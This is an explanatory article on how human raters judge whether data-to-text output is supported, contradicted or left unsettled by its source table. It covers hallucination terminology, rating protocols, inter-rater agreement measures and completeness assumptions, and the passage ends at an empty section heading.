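# How human raters judge whether generated text is supported by its source table

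## What raters compare, and the three ways a statement can relate to a table

Data-to-text generation means automatically writing prose from structured data, such as a table, a set of database records or a JSON file (a common format for storing labelled values). Such programs write weather forecasts, match reports and short biographies. Their sentences can read well and still contain something that is missing from the data or contradicted by them. Researchers call such content hallucination. Software can search for it, but *Do My Eyes Deceive Me?* (Schmidtová, Calò and colleagues, 2025) describes human judgement as the gold standard. The paper surveys 64 human evaluations of hallucination, nine of them on data-to-text generation.

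### What a rater has in front of them

The source table is the structured data against which a rater judges a text, whatever its format. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) includes database records and knowledge graphs (networks of linked facts) along with ordinary tables. In practice, most of these can be reduced to pairs of an attribute and its value. *WikiTableT* (Chen, Wiseman and Gimpel, 2020), a dataset of about 1.5 million Wikipedia article sections with matching data, stores every table as a list of records, each one a pair such as "director" and "Henry Levin".

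The Wikipedia section in that dataset is the reference text, meaning the human-written text paired with the table. Systems learn from reference texts, and many automatic scores measure how closely a new text resembles one. But reference texts are a poor standard of accuracy. Compilers of large datasets often match texts to tables by rule of thumb, as Ji and colleagues explain, so the human text may contain facts that the table lacks, and a system trained on such pairs learns to add unsupported facts. *FreshTab* (Onderková, Plátek and colleagues, 2025) uses no reference texts because it gathers new Wikipedia tables every month, too quickly for people to write references for them.

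Raters usually compare a text with a table. In WikiTableT, crowd workers saw only the text when they rated grammar and coherence. To rate accuracy, they also saw the table and graded from 1 to 5 how far the text "is supported by the facts in the following table". A separate set of questions showed the generated text next to the reference text. Chen and colleagues used only texts of under 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) on selected topics, because raters in their pilot studies had struggled with long texts and unfamiliar subjects.

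In the FreshTab task, by contrast, raters read a claim beside its table, highlight the words that are wrong, and label them incorrect, not checkable, misleading or other. Each highlighted stretch of words is called a span. Of the evaluations that Schmidtová and colleagues surveyed, 28 had raters sort outputs into categories, 14 used a graded scale and 12 used spans. Spans record where each error occurs, which is lost when a rater grades the whole text with one number.

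### Supported, contradicted, unsupported

An invented film will serve as the example.

| Attribute | Value |
| --- | --- |
| Title | The Long Field |
| Director | Ana Ruiz |
| Released | 2014 |
| Country | Spain |
| Running time | 98 minutes |

Suppose that four systems each write a text from this table:

- Text 1: "Ana Ruiz directed this Spanish film. It runs for just over an hour and a half."
- Text 2: "Ana Ruiz directed the film. It won a prize at Cannes."
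- Text 3: "The film won a prize at Cannes. Critics praised its photography."
- Text 4: "Ana Ruiz directed this Spanish film. It runs for just over an hour and a half. It came out in 2016."

A statement is supported if the table contains it or if it follows from the table by inferences the rating instructions allow. It is contradicted if it and the table cannot both be right. It is unsupported if neither holds, so a reader with only the table could not tell whether it is true. The four texts contain six different statements.

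| Statement | Found in | Relation to the table |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ana Ruiz directed the film | Texts 1, 2 and 4 | Supported |
| The film is Spanish | Texts 1 and 4 | Supported |
| It runs for just over an hour and a half | Texts 1 and 4 | Supported |
| It won a prize at Cannes | Texts 2 and 3 | Unsupported |
| Critics praised its photography | Text 3 | Unsupported |
| It came out in 2016 | Text 4 | Contradicted (the table has 2014) |

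A sentence is sometimes too large a unit to judge, because it can make more than one statement. The first sentence of Text 1 makes two, one about the director and one about the country, and either could be wrong even if the other were right. Checking the running time takes a little arithmetic (98 minutes is an hour and 38 minutes) and some leeway in interpreting "just over"; researchers disagree about how far such steps may go. A text is faithful if it contains only supported statements, so only Text 1 is faithful here. Texts 2 and 4 are partially supported, meaning that some of their statements are supported and others are not.

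### The same relations under other names

Natural language inference, a long-established task in language research, uses the same three-way division. A reader or a program decides whether a premise entails a hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither, which is called "neutral". When the table is the premise and the statement is the hypothesis, "entailment" corresponds to "supported" and "neutral" to "unsupported".

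*INFOTABS* (Gupta, Mehta and colleagues, 2020) uses 2,540 fact boxes from Wikipedia as premises. Crowd workers wrote three sentences for each box: one true given the table, one false, and one that might or might not be true. The box on dressage, the equestrian sport, has a row reading "Mixed gender: Yes", which entails that both men and women compete. Another row gives the sport's presence as worldwide, and the dataset treats the claim that its federation governs it only in the U.S. as a contradiction. The neutral sentence, that a dressage athlete can take part in both individual and team events, is close to being entailed. The box lists both kinds of competition, but presumably leaves open whether one person may enter both.

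Other workers then labelled the sentences without knowing which label the writers had intended. The majority label matched the intended one for 79 to 84 per cent of the sentences, depending on the part of the dataset. People can therefore apply the three relations to tables, but readers sometimes interpret a sentence differently from its writer.

Inference also has a direction, and Dušek and Kasner (2020) checked both directions in *Evaluating Semantic Accuracy of Data-to-Text Generation with Natural Language Inference*. They turned each record into a plain sentence with a template and passed the result to a language model trained for inference. They counted the text as containing a hallucination if the data did not entail it, and as omitting a record if it did not entail that record. In their example, the data describe Blue Spice as a pub in the riverside area, and the text reads "You can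 bring your kids to Blue Spice in the riverside area." The text fails both checks because it adds the claim about children and omits that Blue Spice is a pub. The model scored the claim about children as a probable contradiction (0.72, against 0.17 for neutral), although neither record rules out children. This error did not affect the final result, because the method treats everything short of entailment as hallucination and so does not separate contradicted text from unsupported text.

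Hallucination research uses the terms intrinsic and extrinsic, which fit the three relations less neatly. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) studied one-sentence summaries of news articles and sorted hallucinations by where the material came from. An intrinsic hallucination misrepresents names or ideas from the source, while an extrinsic one adds material that the source does not contain. The paper's phrase "not supported" covers both, including contradictions. Ji and colleagues kept the two terms but defined them by how the output relates to the source. The source contradicts an intrinsic hallucination, and neither supports nor contradicts an extrinsic one. In their data-to-text example, a basketball report gives the Houston Rockets a record of 18 wins and 4 losses where the table has 18 and 5, which is an intrinsic hallucination.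 The same report's claim that Houston had "won two straight games" is extrinsic because the table has no information about this.

The same statement can be classified differently under these two definitions. "It came out in 2016" contradicts the film table, so it is intrinsic for Ji and colleagues. But 2016 appears nowhere in the table, and Maynez and colleagues treat a year as extrinsic if the article never mentions it. "Ana Ruiz is Spanish" would be intrinsic for Maynez and colleagues, because it is built from material in the table, attaching the film's country to its director. It would be extrinsic for Ji and colleagues, because the table neither confirms it nor rules it out.

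More recent work has redefined the terms again. In *HalluLens*, a benchmark for large language models, Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) call an output intrinsic if it contradicts the input or goes beyond it, and extrinsic if it is inconsistent with the model's training data. *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) makes nearly the same distinction. According to *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026), the terms changed because the older definition assumes a single explicit input, and much of what language models now write has none. In *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) go further and sort claims into true, false and unknown relative to a chosen reference, which may be a document, a database or the real world. They count only false claims as hallucination.

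The Cannes prize in Text 2 is therefore an extrinsic hallucination under the 2022 definition and an intrinsic one in HalluLens. Liu and colleagues would not count it as a hallucination if the film table is the reference. Schmidtová and colleagues found that most human evaluations left it vague whether raters should look only for contradictions or also for content they could not verify. Five gave no definition of hallucination, and one gave the top mark for "no stuff that is not factual". Published hallucination rates are hard to compare unless the reader knows whether each one counts statements like the Cannes prize.

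### What support leaves out

Support is a narrow property. A text can have it and be badly written, or leave out most of the table, or be false.

Raters find it hardest to set aside fluency, the quality of the language. Maynez and colleagues strictly instructed their raters to assess only hallucination and ignore the quality of the summary. Where the two judgements are less clearly separated, fluency affects the accuracy scores. Dušek and Kasner compared their automatic check with crowd ratings from WebNLG, a collection of short texts generated from linked facts, and found that raters tended to mark down texts that were accurate but ungrammatical or poorly organised. When they re-examined 100 cases in which the check and the crowd disagreed, they sided with the check in 42. They were judging their own method, so the exact figure deserves some caution, but it is plausible that bad grammar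 lowers accuracy scores.

Coverage is how much of the table a text expresses. Text 1 is faithful but covers little. It omits the title and the year, and "just over an hour and a half" is less exact than 98 minutes, so a reader could not recover three of the five rows from it. *ToTTo* (2020), a dataset of Wikipedia tables with one-sentence descriptions, has separate questions for fluency, faithfulness and coverage, and measures coverage against the reference texts. It also relaxes faithfulness by accepting a statement that either the table or a reference text supports. The human evaluation in *Towards Faithful Neural Table-to-Text Generation with Content-Matching Constraints* (2020) instead defines faithfulness through both precision, the share of a text's facts that are right, and recall, the share of the expected facts that the text includes. An accurate text therefore scores lower if it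 omits expected facts.

A statement can be true without being supported by the table. If The Long Field were a real film that had won at Cannes, everything in Text 2 would be true, but the table still wouldn't support the claim about the prize. If the table had the wrong year, a text with the right year would be true but contradicted by the table. *Handling Divergent Reference Texts when Evaluating Table-to-Text Generation* (2019) had crowd workers choose the better of two sentences about a table. Under its rating instructions, extra information counted against a sentence "even if it is true/valuable information".

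Maynez and colleagues argued for a looser rule, under which a summary may draw on background knowledge as long as the result is factual. However, more than 90 per cent of the extrinsic hallucinations they found in the output of systems from 2020 and earlier were wrong. Ji and colleagues report very little tolerance for additions of any kind in data-to-text generation, and they mention tables of patient information as a case where the reason is clear.

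### Grades and agreement

In many studies, raters give a grade, usually on an ordinal scale, where the grades have a fixed order but no fixed distance between them. The WebNLG raters, for example, chose among 1 (incorrect), 2 (medium) and 3 (correct), but the step from 1 to 2 may not be the same size as the step from 2 to 3. Researchers routinely average the grades, which assumes that the steps are equal. Five-point scales for support, like the one in WikiTableT, have the same problem.

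To find out whether raters give the same grades, many studies report Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is the disagreement observed among the raters, and D_e is the disagreement expected from shuffling the same grades at random across the items. Alpha is 1 when the raters agree on everything and 0 when they agree no more than they would by chance. *The emotions that we perceive in music* (2019) explains that alpha can fall below 0 if raters disagree systematically or the sample is very small. Alpha works with any number of raters and with missing ratings.

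The correction for chance matters most when one label dominates. Suppose two raters each label 20 statements and find 19 supported and one unsupported, but they pick different statements as unsupported. They agree on 18 of the 20, or 90 per cent. Randomly shuffling their labels would produce disagreement about 9.7 per cent of the time, slightly less than the 10 per cent observed, so alpha is about −0.03. The raters agree that unsupported statements are rare but show no sign of agreeing on which ones they are.

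The ordinal version of Krippendorff's alpha counts distant grades as a larger disagreement than neighbouring ones. It sets the size of each gap by how often raters used the grades in between, so it does not assume that the steps are equal. *What Prediction Markets Can See* (2026), a study that relied on several coders, describes this method in its appendix and gives Krippendorff's conventional minimum for drawing even tentative conclusions, an alpha of 0.67.

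## When a statement counts as supported: paraphrase, inference and background knowledge

A table consists of labels and values, so any sentence about it is a rewording. A rater who accepts "Ana Ruiz directed the film" because a row reads "Director: Ana Ruiz" has turned a noun into a verb and assumed that the row describes the film. Nobody objects to these steps, but rating protocols disagree about how many more a rater may allow and whether those steps may rely on facts from outside the table.

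The invented film The Long Field is Spanish and runs 98 minutes. Inferring "It is a European film" requires knowing that Spain is in Europe, which nearly every reader knows. Inferring "It is long enough to enter the Academy Awards as a feature" requires knowing the Academy's 40-minute threshold, which few readers know. Both statements follow from the table once the reader supplies the missing fact, so a protocol has to specify how much background knowledge raters may use.

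### Rewording, rounding and calculation

Instructions that mention paraphrase usually allow it outright. *Averaging Bias* (2026), a study of faithfulness ratings for summaries, includes a deliberately strict prompt for judging single sentences, but even this prompt allows changes of style because "only factual content matters". Numbers need more care because a claim can use a correct figure for the wrong thing. In *LOOMSUM* (Zhou, You and colleagues, 2026), raters checked claims from summaries of financial reports against the reports' tables and text. They could accept a number written in a different format, but had to confirm that it belonged to the right entity, measure, unit and reporting period. A 2014 revenue figure in the table would therefore not support a claim about 2015 revenue.

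Leniency usually begins with rounding. *TATA* (Gehrmann, Ruder and colleagues, 2022) presents a dataset of tables and sentences in nine languages, taken from the reports of a health survey programme. Raters answered yes or no to whether everything in a sentence was "fully attributable to the table, its title, and its unit of measure", and a single error meant no. But they could be lenient if a number was "off by a bit", and the instructions give the examples of 3% for 3.5% and "two thirds" for 70%. The first example is quite generous, since 3% understates the value by a seventh and most people would not round that way. The instructions set no limit except that a number must not deviate "significantly", so raters have to decide whether 3% for 3.9% would pass.

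The question includes the title and unit because cells often mean little without them. In one table, the value in the row "Own a home alone or jointly" and the column "Women" is 18. Only the line above the table shows that this is a percentage of women aged 15 to 49, not a count. Gehrmann and colleagues examined 50 English examples and found that 43 per cent of the reference texts used the unit and about a third used the title.

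The same table has 40 for men, so checking the claim that men are more than twice as likely as women to own a home requires dividing 40 by 18, which gives about 2.2. Other claims require a search through many cells. The rating instructions include a table of fertility rates in Kenya and a sentence saying that fertility is lowest in Nairobi province, followed by Central, and highest in North Eastern. The instructions count this sentence as attributable, although a rater has to compare all eight provinces to check it. More than 75 per cent of the sentences that passed the attribution question required reasoning over several cells, so a rule against calculation would have excluded most of them.

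*From Tables to Quantified Statements* (2026) splits faithfulness into two conditions. A statement is grounded if it refers only to variables, entities, categories and values in the table, and accurate if it is true of the relevant cells. "Every province except Nairobi and Central has a fertility rate above 4" meets both conditions, because the other six provinces have rates from 4.4 to 5.9. If the threshold were 4.5, the statement would still be grounded but would be inaccurate, because Eastern province's rate is 4.4.

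Stricter wordings are less clear about calculation. In *SCOPE* (2025), raters compared two descriptions of a table and counted a description as faithful only if all its information was "directly supported by the content of the table". Under the prompt in *Averaging Bias*, a sentence also passes if the source "trivially" entails it, and the judge is to reject it when in doubt. Neither set of instructions makes clear whether a claim that one value is the lowest of eight is directly supported or trivially entailed, so careful raters could disagree.

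Calculation and background knowledge raise different problems. A rater may get a long calculation wrong, but two careful raters with the same table and the same rule should reach the same answer. Background knowledge adds a fact that the table does not contain and that some raters may not know.

### Six sources of doubt

It is often hard to tell whether a fact comes from the table or from the reader's background knowledge. Eisenstadt and Elhadad (2021) met this problem when checking texts from WebNLG for *Evaluation Guidelines to Deal with Implicit Phenomena to Assess Factuality*. They marked each pair of data and text as reliable, as missing some of the data, as containing extra content, or as having both faults. In more than half of the pairs, they were unsure how to treat something that the text or the data only implied, and they sorted these doubts into six cases.

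One source of doubt is a label that itself contains information. WebNLG identifies a place as "Fall Creek Township, Madison County Indiana". A reader can infer that Fall Creek is a township in Madison County and that the county is in Indiana, although the data doesn't list these as separate facts. The reader also knows not to infer that Fall is a creek. The commas in this label mark location, but they could mark something else in labels for other types of things. Raters therefore have to decide whether a text that places the township in Indiana has added anything, and whether a text that leaves Indiana out has omitted anything.

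A bridging reference is a phrase that the reader must connect to something mentioned earlier. One reference text names Ranil Wickremesinghe as the leader of Sri Lanka, "but in the Eastern Province it is Austin Fernando". The sentence makes sense only if the province belongs to Sri Lanka, which the data show only through a label. In the data for another example, Smith built both a palace and an opera house. The text gives the palace's location and then adds that "the architect John Smith also built the Opera House". Readers can infer from "the architect" and "also" that Smith built the palace, though the text never states it.

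Joining separate facts with a conjunction can imply something the data do not show. The data on Andrew Rayel, a trance musician, list several values under a relation that covers both bands and individual artists. The reference text joins them with "and" and calls them all musical artists, which the data do not establish. Similarly, if a man was a president, a businessman and a television host at different times, saying that he "is" all three suggests that he holds the positions at the same time.

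Pragmatic inference concerns what a choice of words suggests beyond its literal meaning. The "but" in the Sri Lankan sentence suggests that a province would normally have the same leader as the country. Another text calls William Anders "a US national (although born in British Hong Kong)". The data give his nationality and birthplace, and "although" adds the assumption that people born abroad are not normally US nationals. "The language spoken in the Philippines is Philippines Spanish" implies that the country has only one language, but the data only list it as a language spoken there. The strict prompt in *Averaging Bias* allows connectives such as "In summary" because they have no factual content. "But" and "although" are harder to allow because they can suggest claims that the data do not contain.

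Units and rounding caused outright errors. For the minor planet 1994 VK8, the data give the farthest distance from the Sun in kilometres, but no unit for the closest distance or the orbital period. The reference text gives both in kilometres. Eisenstadt and Elhadad point out that this is wrong for the period, which is a length of time. It must also be wrong for the closest distance, which would then be more than 900 times as large as the farthest one. In metres, it would be slightly smaller than the farthest distance, as it should be. A rater who let the writer fill in a unit that seemed obvious would have accepted both errors.

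The last case is implicit world knowledge. One text calls Aaron Turner a musician, although the data list a genre, two musical associations and a starting year for him but no occupation. In other examples, the data place a city in a county and the same city in a state, and the writer concludes that the county is in the state. This case also covers redundant data, where the question is whether a text that says a rocket launches from a particular pad at a spaceport has left out the separate fact that the rocket launches from the spaceport.

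Eisenstadt and Elhadad counted these doubts in 200 pairs. Half were original WebNLG pairs, and in the other half they had added, removed or altered a fact in the data. One pair could raise several doubts.

| Source of doubt | All 200 pairs | The 100 original pairs | Original pairs judged reliable |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Informative labels | 52 | 30 | 23 |
| Bridging references | 12 | 3 | 3 |
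| Conjunctions | 35 | 22 | 20 |
| Pragmatic inference | 63 | 30 | 22 |
| Units and rounding | 12 | 2 | 2 |
| World knowledge, implied or redundant data | 81 | 46 | 29 |

World knowledge was the most common source of doubt, but it seldom led to a verdict of extra content. Of the 46 original pairs where it raised doubt, 29 were judged reliable, 12 were only missing something, and five had extra content. Even in those five, the extra content may have been elsewhere in the text.

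Their general rule is lenient. Following Dušek and Kasner's entailment check, they recommend treating the data as a text and using world knowledge and common sense to decide whether it means the same as the generated text. They argue that such small pieces of data have no precise meaning of their own, because the data don't show whether a relation holds for a group or for each member, or when it held. The paper gives only this general principle, and the rulings on the six cases are in separate guidelines released with the annotated data.

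One worked example suggests that the principle is hard to apply evenly. The data list the astronomer N. R. Pogson's birthplace as Nottingham and his nationality as "England". The text gives his birthplace as "Nottingham in the U.K." and omits his nationality. The annotators marked "Nottingham in the U.K." as extra and the nationality as missing, though they noted that birth in the U.K. might imply the nationality. Most people know which country Nottingham is in, so a rater given only the general principle could reasonably have accepted the phrase.

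### Everyday knowledge and the middle grade

Filippova (2020), in *Controlled Hallucinations*, defined a sentence as faithful if it was supported by the table "or by non-expert background knowledge". Raters read sentences that systems had generated from the fact tables of Wikipedia biographies and labelled each one "faithful", "mostly faithful" or "not faithful". The study used 200 examples and collected three ratings for each table and output.

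The paper does not separately define the middle grade, "mostly faithful", but reports that raters often chose it for inferences, such as calling someone French because the table gave Paris as the birthplace, or a soccer player because it gave the position "midfielder" and the club Juventus. The first inference is less safe than the second, because plenty of people born in Paris are not French, and Filippova concedes that "an exception is thinkable". It is hard to imagine a Juventus midfielder who does not play soccer.

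How one counts the "mostly faithful" grade matters a great deal. The paper reports the share of sentences rated faithful and, in brackets, the share rated either faithful or mostly faithful. The difference between the two is the share rated mostly faithful.

| System (2018 to 2020) | Faithful | Mostly faithful | Not faithful |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Liu and colleagues' system | 41% | 14% | 45% |
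| Standard system, no control of hallucination | 51% | 16% | 33% |
| Tian and colleagues' system, built to avoid hallucination | 68% | 24% | 8% |
| Fillippova's system, word-overlap version | 76% | 6% | 18% |
| Fillippova's system, language-model version | 66% | 14% | 20% |

If only "faithful" counts as supported, the word-overlap version scores 76 per cent and Tian and colleagues' system scores 68. If "mostly faithful" also counts, Tian and colleagues' system leads by 92 per cent to 82. If "mostly faithful" earns half a point, the two are nearly level, with 79 for the word-overlap version and 80 for Tian and colleagues' system. With 200 examples, the 8-point lead under the strict count is close to what chance could produce, while the 10-point lead under the lenient count is less likely to be due to chance. Filippova describes the new methods as comparable or better on the strict count and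 worse on the lenient one.

The way the word-overlap version works probably explains why so few of its sentences got the middle grade. Fillippova labelled every training example with an estimate of how much of its text the table did not account for, then asked the trained system for output of the cleanest kind. For the word-overlap version, the estimate was:

noise = 1 − (words in the text that also occur in the table) / (words in the text)

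The word-overlap version gives "Ana Ruiz directed this Spanish film" a noise score of 1 − 2/6, or 0.67, because only "Ana" and "Ruiz" appear in the film table, although everything in the sentence is supported. A system that learns to avoid such sentences will stay close to the table's wording and make few inferences of any kind. The language-model version instead measured noise by finding words that a model predicted better without the table than with it. It gave a noise score of zero to a sentence calling Ozren Nedoklan a Yugoslav footballer and manager, although the table had no occupation field and did not contain the word "Yugoslav". The model could predict these words from the names of his clubs and the field for his years as a manager. The raters gave this version's sentences the middle grade 14 per cent of the time, against 6 per cent for the word-overlap version.

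Anyone who accepts inferring "French" from "Paris" would judge Tian and colleagues' system more faithful, because it had a much smaller share of outright failures. But Filippova says only that raters "often" used the middle grade for such inferences. Some of the 24 per cent may have been sentences with a small mistake, and the published figures do not separate the two.

Hari, Gupta and Varma (2024) later turned this habit of the raters into a rule. In *Curriculum Learning for Cross-Lingual Data-to-Text Generation With Noisy Data*, they used the language model GPT-4 as a judge and kept Filippova's three labels. In their prompt, a "mostly faithful" text has no unsupported information but "requires some background knowledge". Any unsupported information makes the text "not faithful", so a sentence with one trivial invention, which a rater in 2020 might have called mostly faithful, now gets the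 lowest label.

The new definition is clearer about invented content than about background knowledge. To count as "faithful", a text must require no *expert* background knowledge. Inferring that someone born in Paris is French requires background knowledge, but not expert knowledge, so it fits both of the upper grades. Elsewhere in the paper, Hari and colleagues are stricter. They show a Hindi reference text that describes Chanida Sutthiruang as a Thai cricketer, although the data give only a date of birth and an occupation, and they treat "Thai" as something that cannot be inferred. But the name does suggest Thailand, arguably about as well as a birthplace in Paris suggests France.

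### Expert knowledge and explanations

Allowing only "non-expert" knowledge assumes that raters agree on what an ordinary person knows. *Thesis Proposal* (Onderková, 2026) gives the example of a "fresh breeze", which means a definite range of wind speeds to a meteorologist but a pleasant wind to most other people. If the table gives a wind of 50 kilometres an hour, a meteorologist would reject the phrase, but another reader might accept it. Other assumptions depend on culture or date, such as whether a low number on a rating scale is good or bad, or which version of a sport's rules applied in a given season. Raters may differ in these assumptions, so two raters can follow the same instructions and still judge against different facts.

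Onderková proposes to list the missing assumptions and score a statement by them:

LG = e^(−f(A, M)), where A = Σ w(i)

LG, or "logical grounding", runs from 0 to 1. A sums over the assumptions that a reader must add before the statement follows from the table, and w(i) is the number of plausible ways to interpret assumption i. For example, calling The Long Field Spanish rests on an assumption about the row "Country: Spain". If "Country" could mean where the film was made or where it is set, that assumption has a weight of 2. M counts misleading claims, such as "Alice has two cookies" when Bob also has two. The exact form of f is still open, and finding the assumptions is difficult. A language model asked to spot them flagged 29 per cent of statements, which Onderková considers too many. An advantage of the proposal is that raters must say which fact is missing.

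Explanations are harder to judge than definitions, because a table can show that two things vary together without showing why. In an example from Gehrmann and colleagues' instructions, based on the Kenyan fertility table, a sentence describes differences in fertility as "closely associated with disparities in educational levels" and with the knowledge and use of family planning. They reject the sentence because the table does not give these disparities as reasons. This is clearly right for family planning, since the table has no data on it. Education is less clear, because the table shows the fertility rate falling from 6.7 for women with no education to 3.1 for those with secondary education or more. "Associated with" fairly describes that pattern, but Gehrmann and colleagues read the phrase as a claim about causes.

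The same instructions are more lenient about inferences from numbers, which are acceptable as long as the text does not attribute them to anyone. For example, "the result merits further study" passes, even though no table could establish it, but "Two men claimed that the results merit further study" fails. The rule seems to exempt harmless comment and catch invented people and events.

Zhou and colleagues would probably reject the comment too. Their raters had to judge only by the evidence provided, without using outside knowledge or assuming unstated relations. An interpretation that was plausible "but not stated or licensed by the evidence" counted as unsupported, and causal wording needed stronger evidence than two things occurring together. The raters also judged the link between a number and its explanation separately from the number and the explanation themselves. In an example from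 the 2015 annual report of Commerce Bancshares, an American bank, one system connected the growth in revenue to low interest rates. Both were real, but the source did not connect them in that way.

This rule is less restrictive for financial reports than it would be for a table alone, because a report contains pages of prose in which managers explain the figures, and a summary can draw its explanations from that prose. With only a table, the rule would exclude nearly every explanation. The raters' task was still not simple, even with the rule worded explicitly. They agreed less on whether the evidence supported an analysis (an alpha of 0.479) than on whether it supported a number (0.595).

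### The case for each line

The best argument for strictness is that people read a generated report to learn what the data contain. If a system adds facts of its own, readers cannot tell which statements come from the table, and a wrong addition reads as smoothly as a right one. Even human writers make such additions, as the units for 1994 VK8 show. Strictness also makes raters more consistent, because otherwise a rater who knows a lot about football or meteorology would pass statements that a colleague has to fail.

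Supporters of a lenient standard can reply that nobody reads a table without background knowledge. The TATA instructions approve a sentence about Kenya that contains "2.8 children per woman", and say that all its details are in the table. But the table's unit is "Total fertility rate", and a reader has to know that this rate is a number of children per woman. Presumably the people who wrote the instructions knew this so well that they did not notice they were relying on it. Doubts about world knowledge, implied facts or redundant facts also arose in 46 of the 100 original, human-written WebNLG pairs, so raters applying a fully literal standard would fault much ordinary human writing.

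A strict rule can also make generated text less useful, because a system can get a perfect score by copying out cells. Onderková and colleagues also ask their raters to grade each claim's depth, disregarding any errors. A claim is "boring" if it states something obvious at a glance, and "insightful" if it is non-trivial and "does some reasoning over the table". A protocol that penalised reasoning would push systems towards boring claims.

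The arguments for leniency are convincing for calculation and for the conventional meaning of labels and units. They are weaker for facts about the world, such as a person's nationality, where the inference may be false. It therefore makes sense to accept calculations and conventional meanings as supported, and to record inferences about the world separately instead of forcing raters to call them faithful or unfaithful. *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (2025) takes a similar approach to summaries. It labels a sentence "Out-Dependent" if a rater can verify it only with external knowledge, and "Ambiguous" if its status depends on how one interprets it. A substantial proportion of the generated sentences were Out-Dependent. With labels like these, a researcher can calculate strict and lenient scores from the same ratings, and a reader can see how much of the difference between two systems comes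 from background knowledge.

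## Telling a contradiction from a statement the table does not settle

When a table does not support a statement, a rater still has to decide whether the table contradicts it or leaves it open. *Precision Is Not Faithfulness* (Santillana, 2026) counts a claim about a Formula 1 race as contradicted if the data give a different value for the fact in question, and as unverifiable if the data do not cover that fact. This test is easy to apply to the lap on which a driver changed tyres, but harder to apply to a person's occupation, where two different values can both be true, or to a list of awards that may be incomplete.

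### One value or several

Suppose a table gives a woman's birthplace as Lyon and her occupation as painter. "She was born in Marseille" contradicts the table, because a person has only one birthplace. The table leaves open whether "She was a sculptor" is true, because many painters also make sculptures. The two rows look alike, so a rater can distinguish these cases only by using general knowledge about births and occupations.

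Ritter, Downey and colleagues (2008), in *It's a Contradiction—No, it's Not*, call a relation functional if it allows only one value:

if R(x, y₁) and R(x, y₂), then y₁ = y₂

Two different values for the same subject conflict if the relation is functional, meaning that each subject can have only one value. "Was born in" is functional and "visited" is not, so Mozart can have visited both Salzburg and Vienna but cannot have been born in both. To see that the two birthplaces conflict, a reader must know several things the sentences don't state: that both are about the same Mozart, that people are born in one place, and that neither city is part of the other. A rule against outside knowledge, like the one Zhou and colleagues gave their raters, therefore can't be meant quite literally, because a rater who followed it to the letter could never call a second birthplace a contradiction.

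Two different values can also both be right. Ritter and colleagues searched statements from 117 million web pages for pairs that gave the same subject two values for a relation that seemed to allow only one. They checked 8,844 such pairs by hand and found only 110 genuine contradictions, or 1.2 per cent. The other pairs included Mozart's birthplace as Salzburg and as Austria, his cause of death as renal failure and as kidney disease, and the birth years 1997 and 1883 for two different people named John Smith. The percentage is low partly because a quarter of the 20 relations they used actually allowed more than one value. A rater with one table about one person will also seldom confuse two John Smiths. But differences in precision are common in generated text, and a hurried rater could easily mark "born in Austria" as an error because the table has "Salzburg".

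Many attributes usually have one value but can have several. The table for the invented film The Long Field has "Country: Spain", but films can be co-productions, so "It is a French film" contradicts the table only if that row lists every country involved. Similarly, "It came out in 2016" contradicts "Released: 2014" if both refer to the first release. The table neither supports nor contradicts "It reached French cinemas in 2016".

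### Complete and incomplete tables

When an attribute can have several values, whether a statement contradicts the table or is left unsettled by it depends on whether the table lists them all. *Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases* (Razniewski, Arnaout and colleagues, 2023) describes the two standard ways of reading a collection of facts. The closed-world assumption treats anything missing from the collection as false, while the open-world assumption treats it as unknown. The closed-world assumption suits a company's list of its own employees, or professional sport, where everyone knows which clubs belong to a league. Most large collections built from the web suit the open-world assumption, because nobody expects them to be complete.

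One example is a small table about Marie Curie that lists two awards, the Nobel Prize in Physics and the Franklin Medal, and one citizenship, Polish. Suppose a text says that Curie won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Under the closed reading, which treats anything missing from the table as false, the table contradicts the text. Under the open reading, which treats anything missing as unknown, the text is only unsupported. Curie did win that prize, so the closed reading gives the wrong result here. But under the open reading, a rater can never answer "no" to a question such as whether she was an Australian citizen.

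A common compromise is the partial completeness assumption. If a table gives at least one value for an attribute, the reader assumes that it gives all of them, and if it gives none, the reader assumes nothing. Razniewski and colleagues report that this works very well for attributes that everyone has and that take one or few values, such as birthplace and gender. It fails for Curie's awards, because the table lists two and the reader would wrongly rule out the chemistry prize, and for her citizenship, because she was also a citizen of Russia and France. Even with a method that combined several clues, it was hard to tell whether a list of someone's spouses was complete.

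The effect on a rater's labels is easiest to see if the film's table has one more row, "Awards: Best Photography, Seville".

| Statement | If the row may have gaps | If the row is complete |
| --- | --- | --- |
| It won an award in Seville | Supported | Supported |
| It won a prize at Cannes | Unsupported | Contradicted |
| It has won only one award | Unsupported | Supported |
| It has never won an award | Contradicted | Contradicted |

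The original table has no row for awards. A rater who applied the closed reading to everything would have to say that the table rules out both the Cannes prize and critics praising the photography. Few people would read a fact box that way. Asking whether a particular attribute is complete makes more sense than asking whether the whole table is.

Santillana calls the Formula 1 data complete because, for each decision a team made, they contain every fact a good explanation should cover, such as the number of stops, the laps on which they happened and the finishing position. A text that invents a third stop therefore contradicts the recorded number. But the label "unverifiable" is still necessary, because even complete data on tyres contain nothing about what a driver was thinking. In freer summaries of whole races, language models made many narrative claims that the data could not confirm.

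Some researchers have avoided the problem by removing the middle label. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *TabFact*, collected 118,000 statements about 16,000 Wikipedia tables and labelled each one either entailed or refuted. They left out "neutral" because workers agreed poorly on it and easily confused it with "refuted". Disagreement about whether a table is complete would produce this confusion, although the paper does not test this explanation. The instructions required every statement to be explicitly supported or contradicted.

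Gupta and colleagues kept the neutral label for their Wikipedia fact boxes, and agreement was good, with Cohen's kappa, another measure that corrects for chance, between 0.74 and 0.80. Their workers had an easier job in one respect than raters of generated text, because the writers had deliberately made a third of the sentences impossible to settle. *SemEval-2021 Task 9* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021), a competition on tables from scientific papers, also used three labels: supported, refuted and unknown.

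Instructions that state which attributes to treat as complete could spare raters much of this guesswork. Razniewski and colleagues describe formal statements of this kind, called completeness assertions, and point to everyday versions such as a mark showing that a film's cast list is complete. A known total also helps. If Curie won 37 awards, as in their example, a table that lists two of them holds about 5 per cent and is clearly incomplete.

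### Empty fields, superlatives and swapped names

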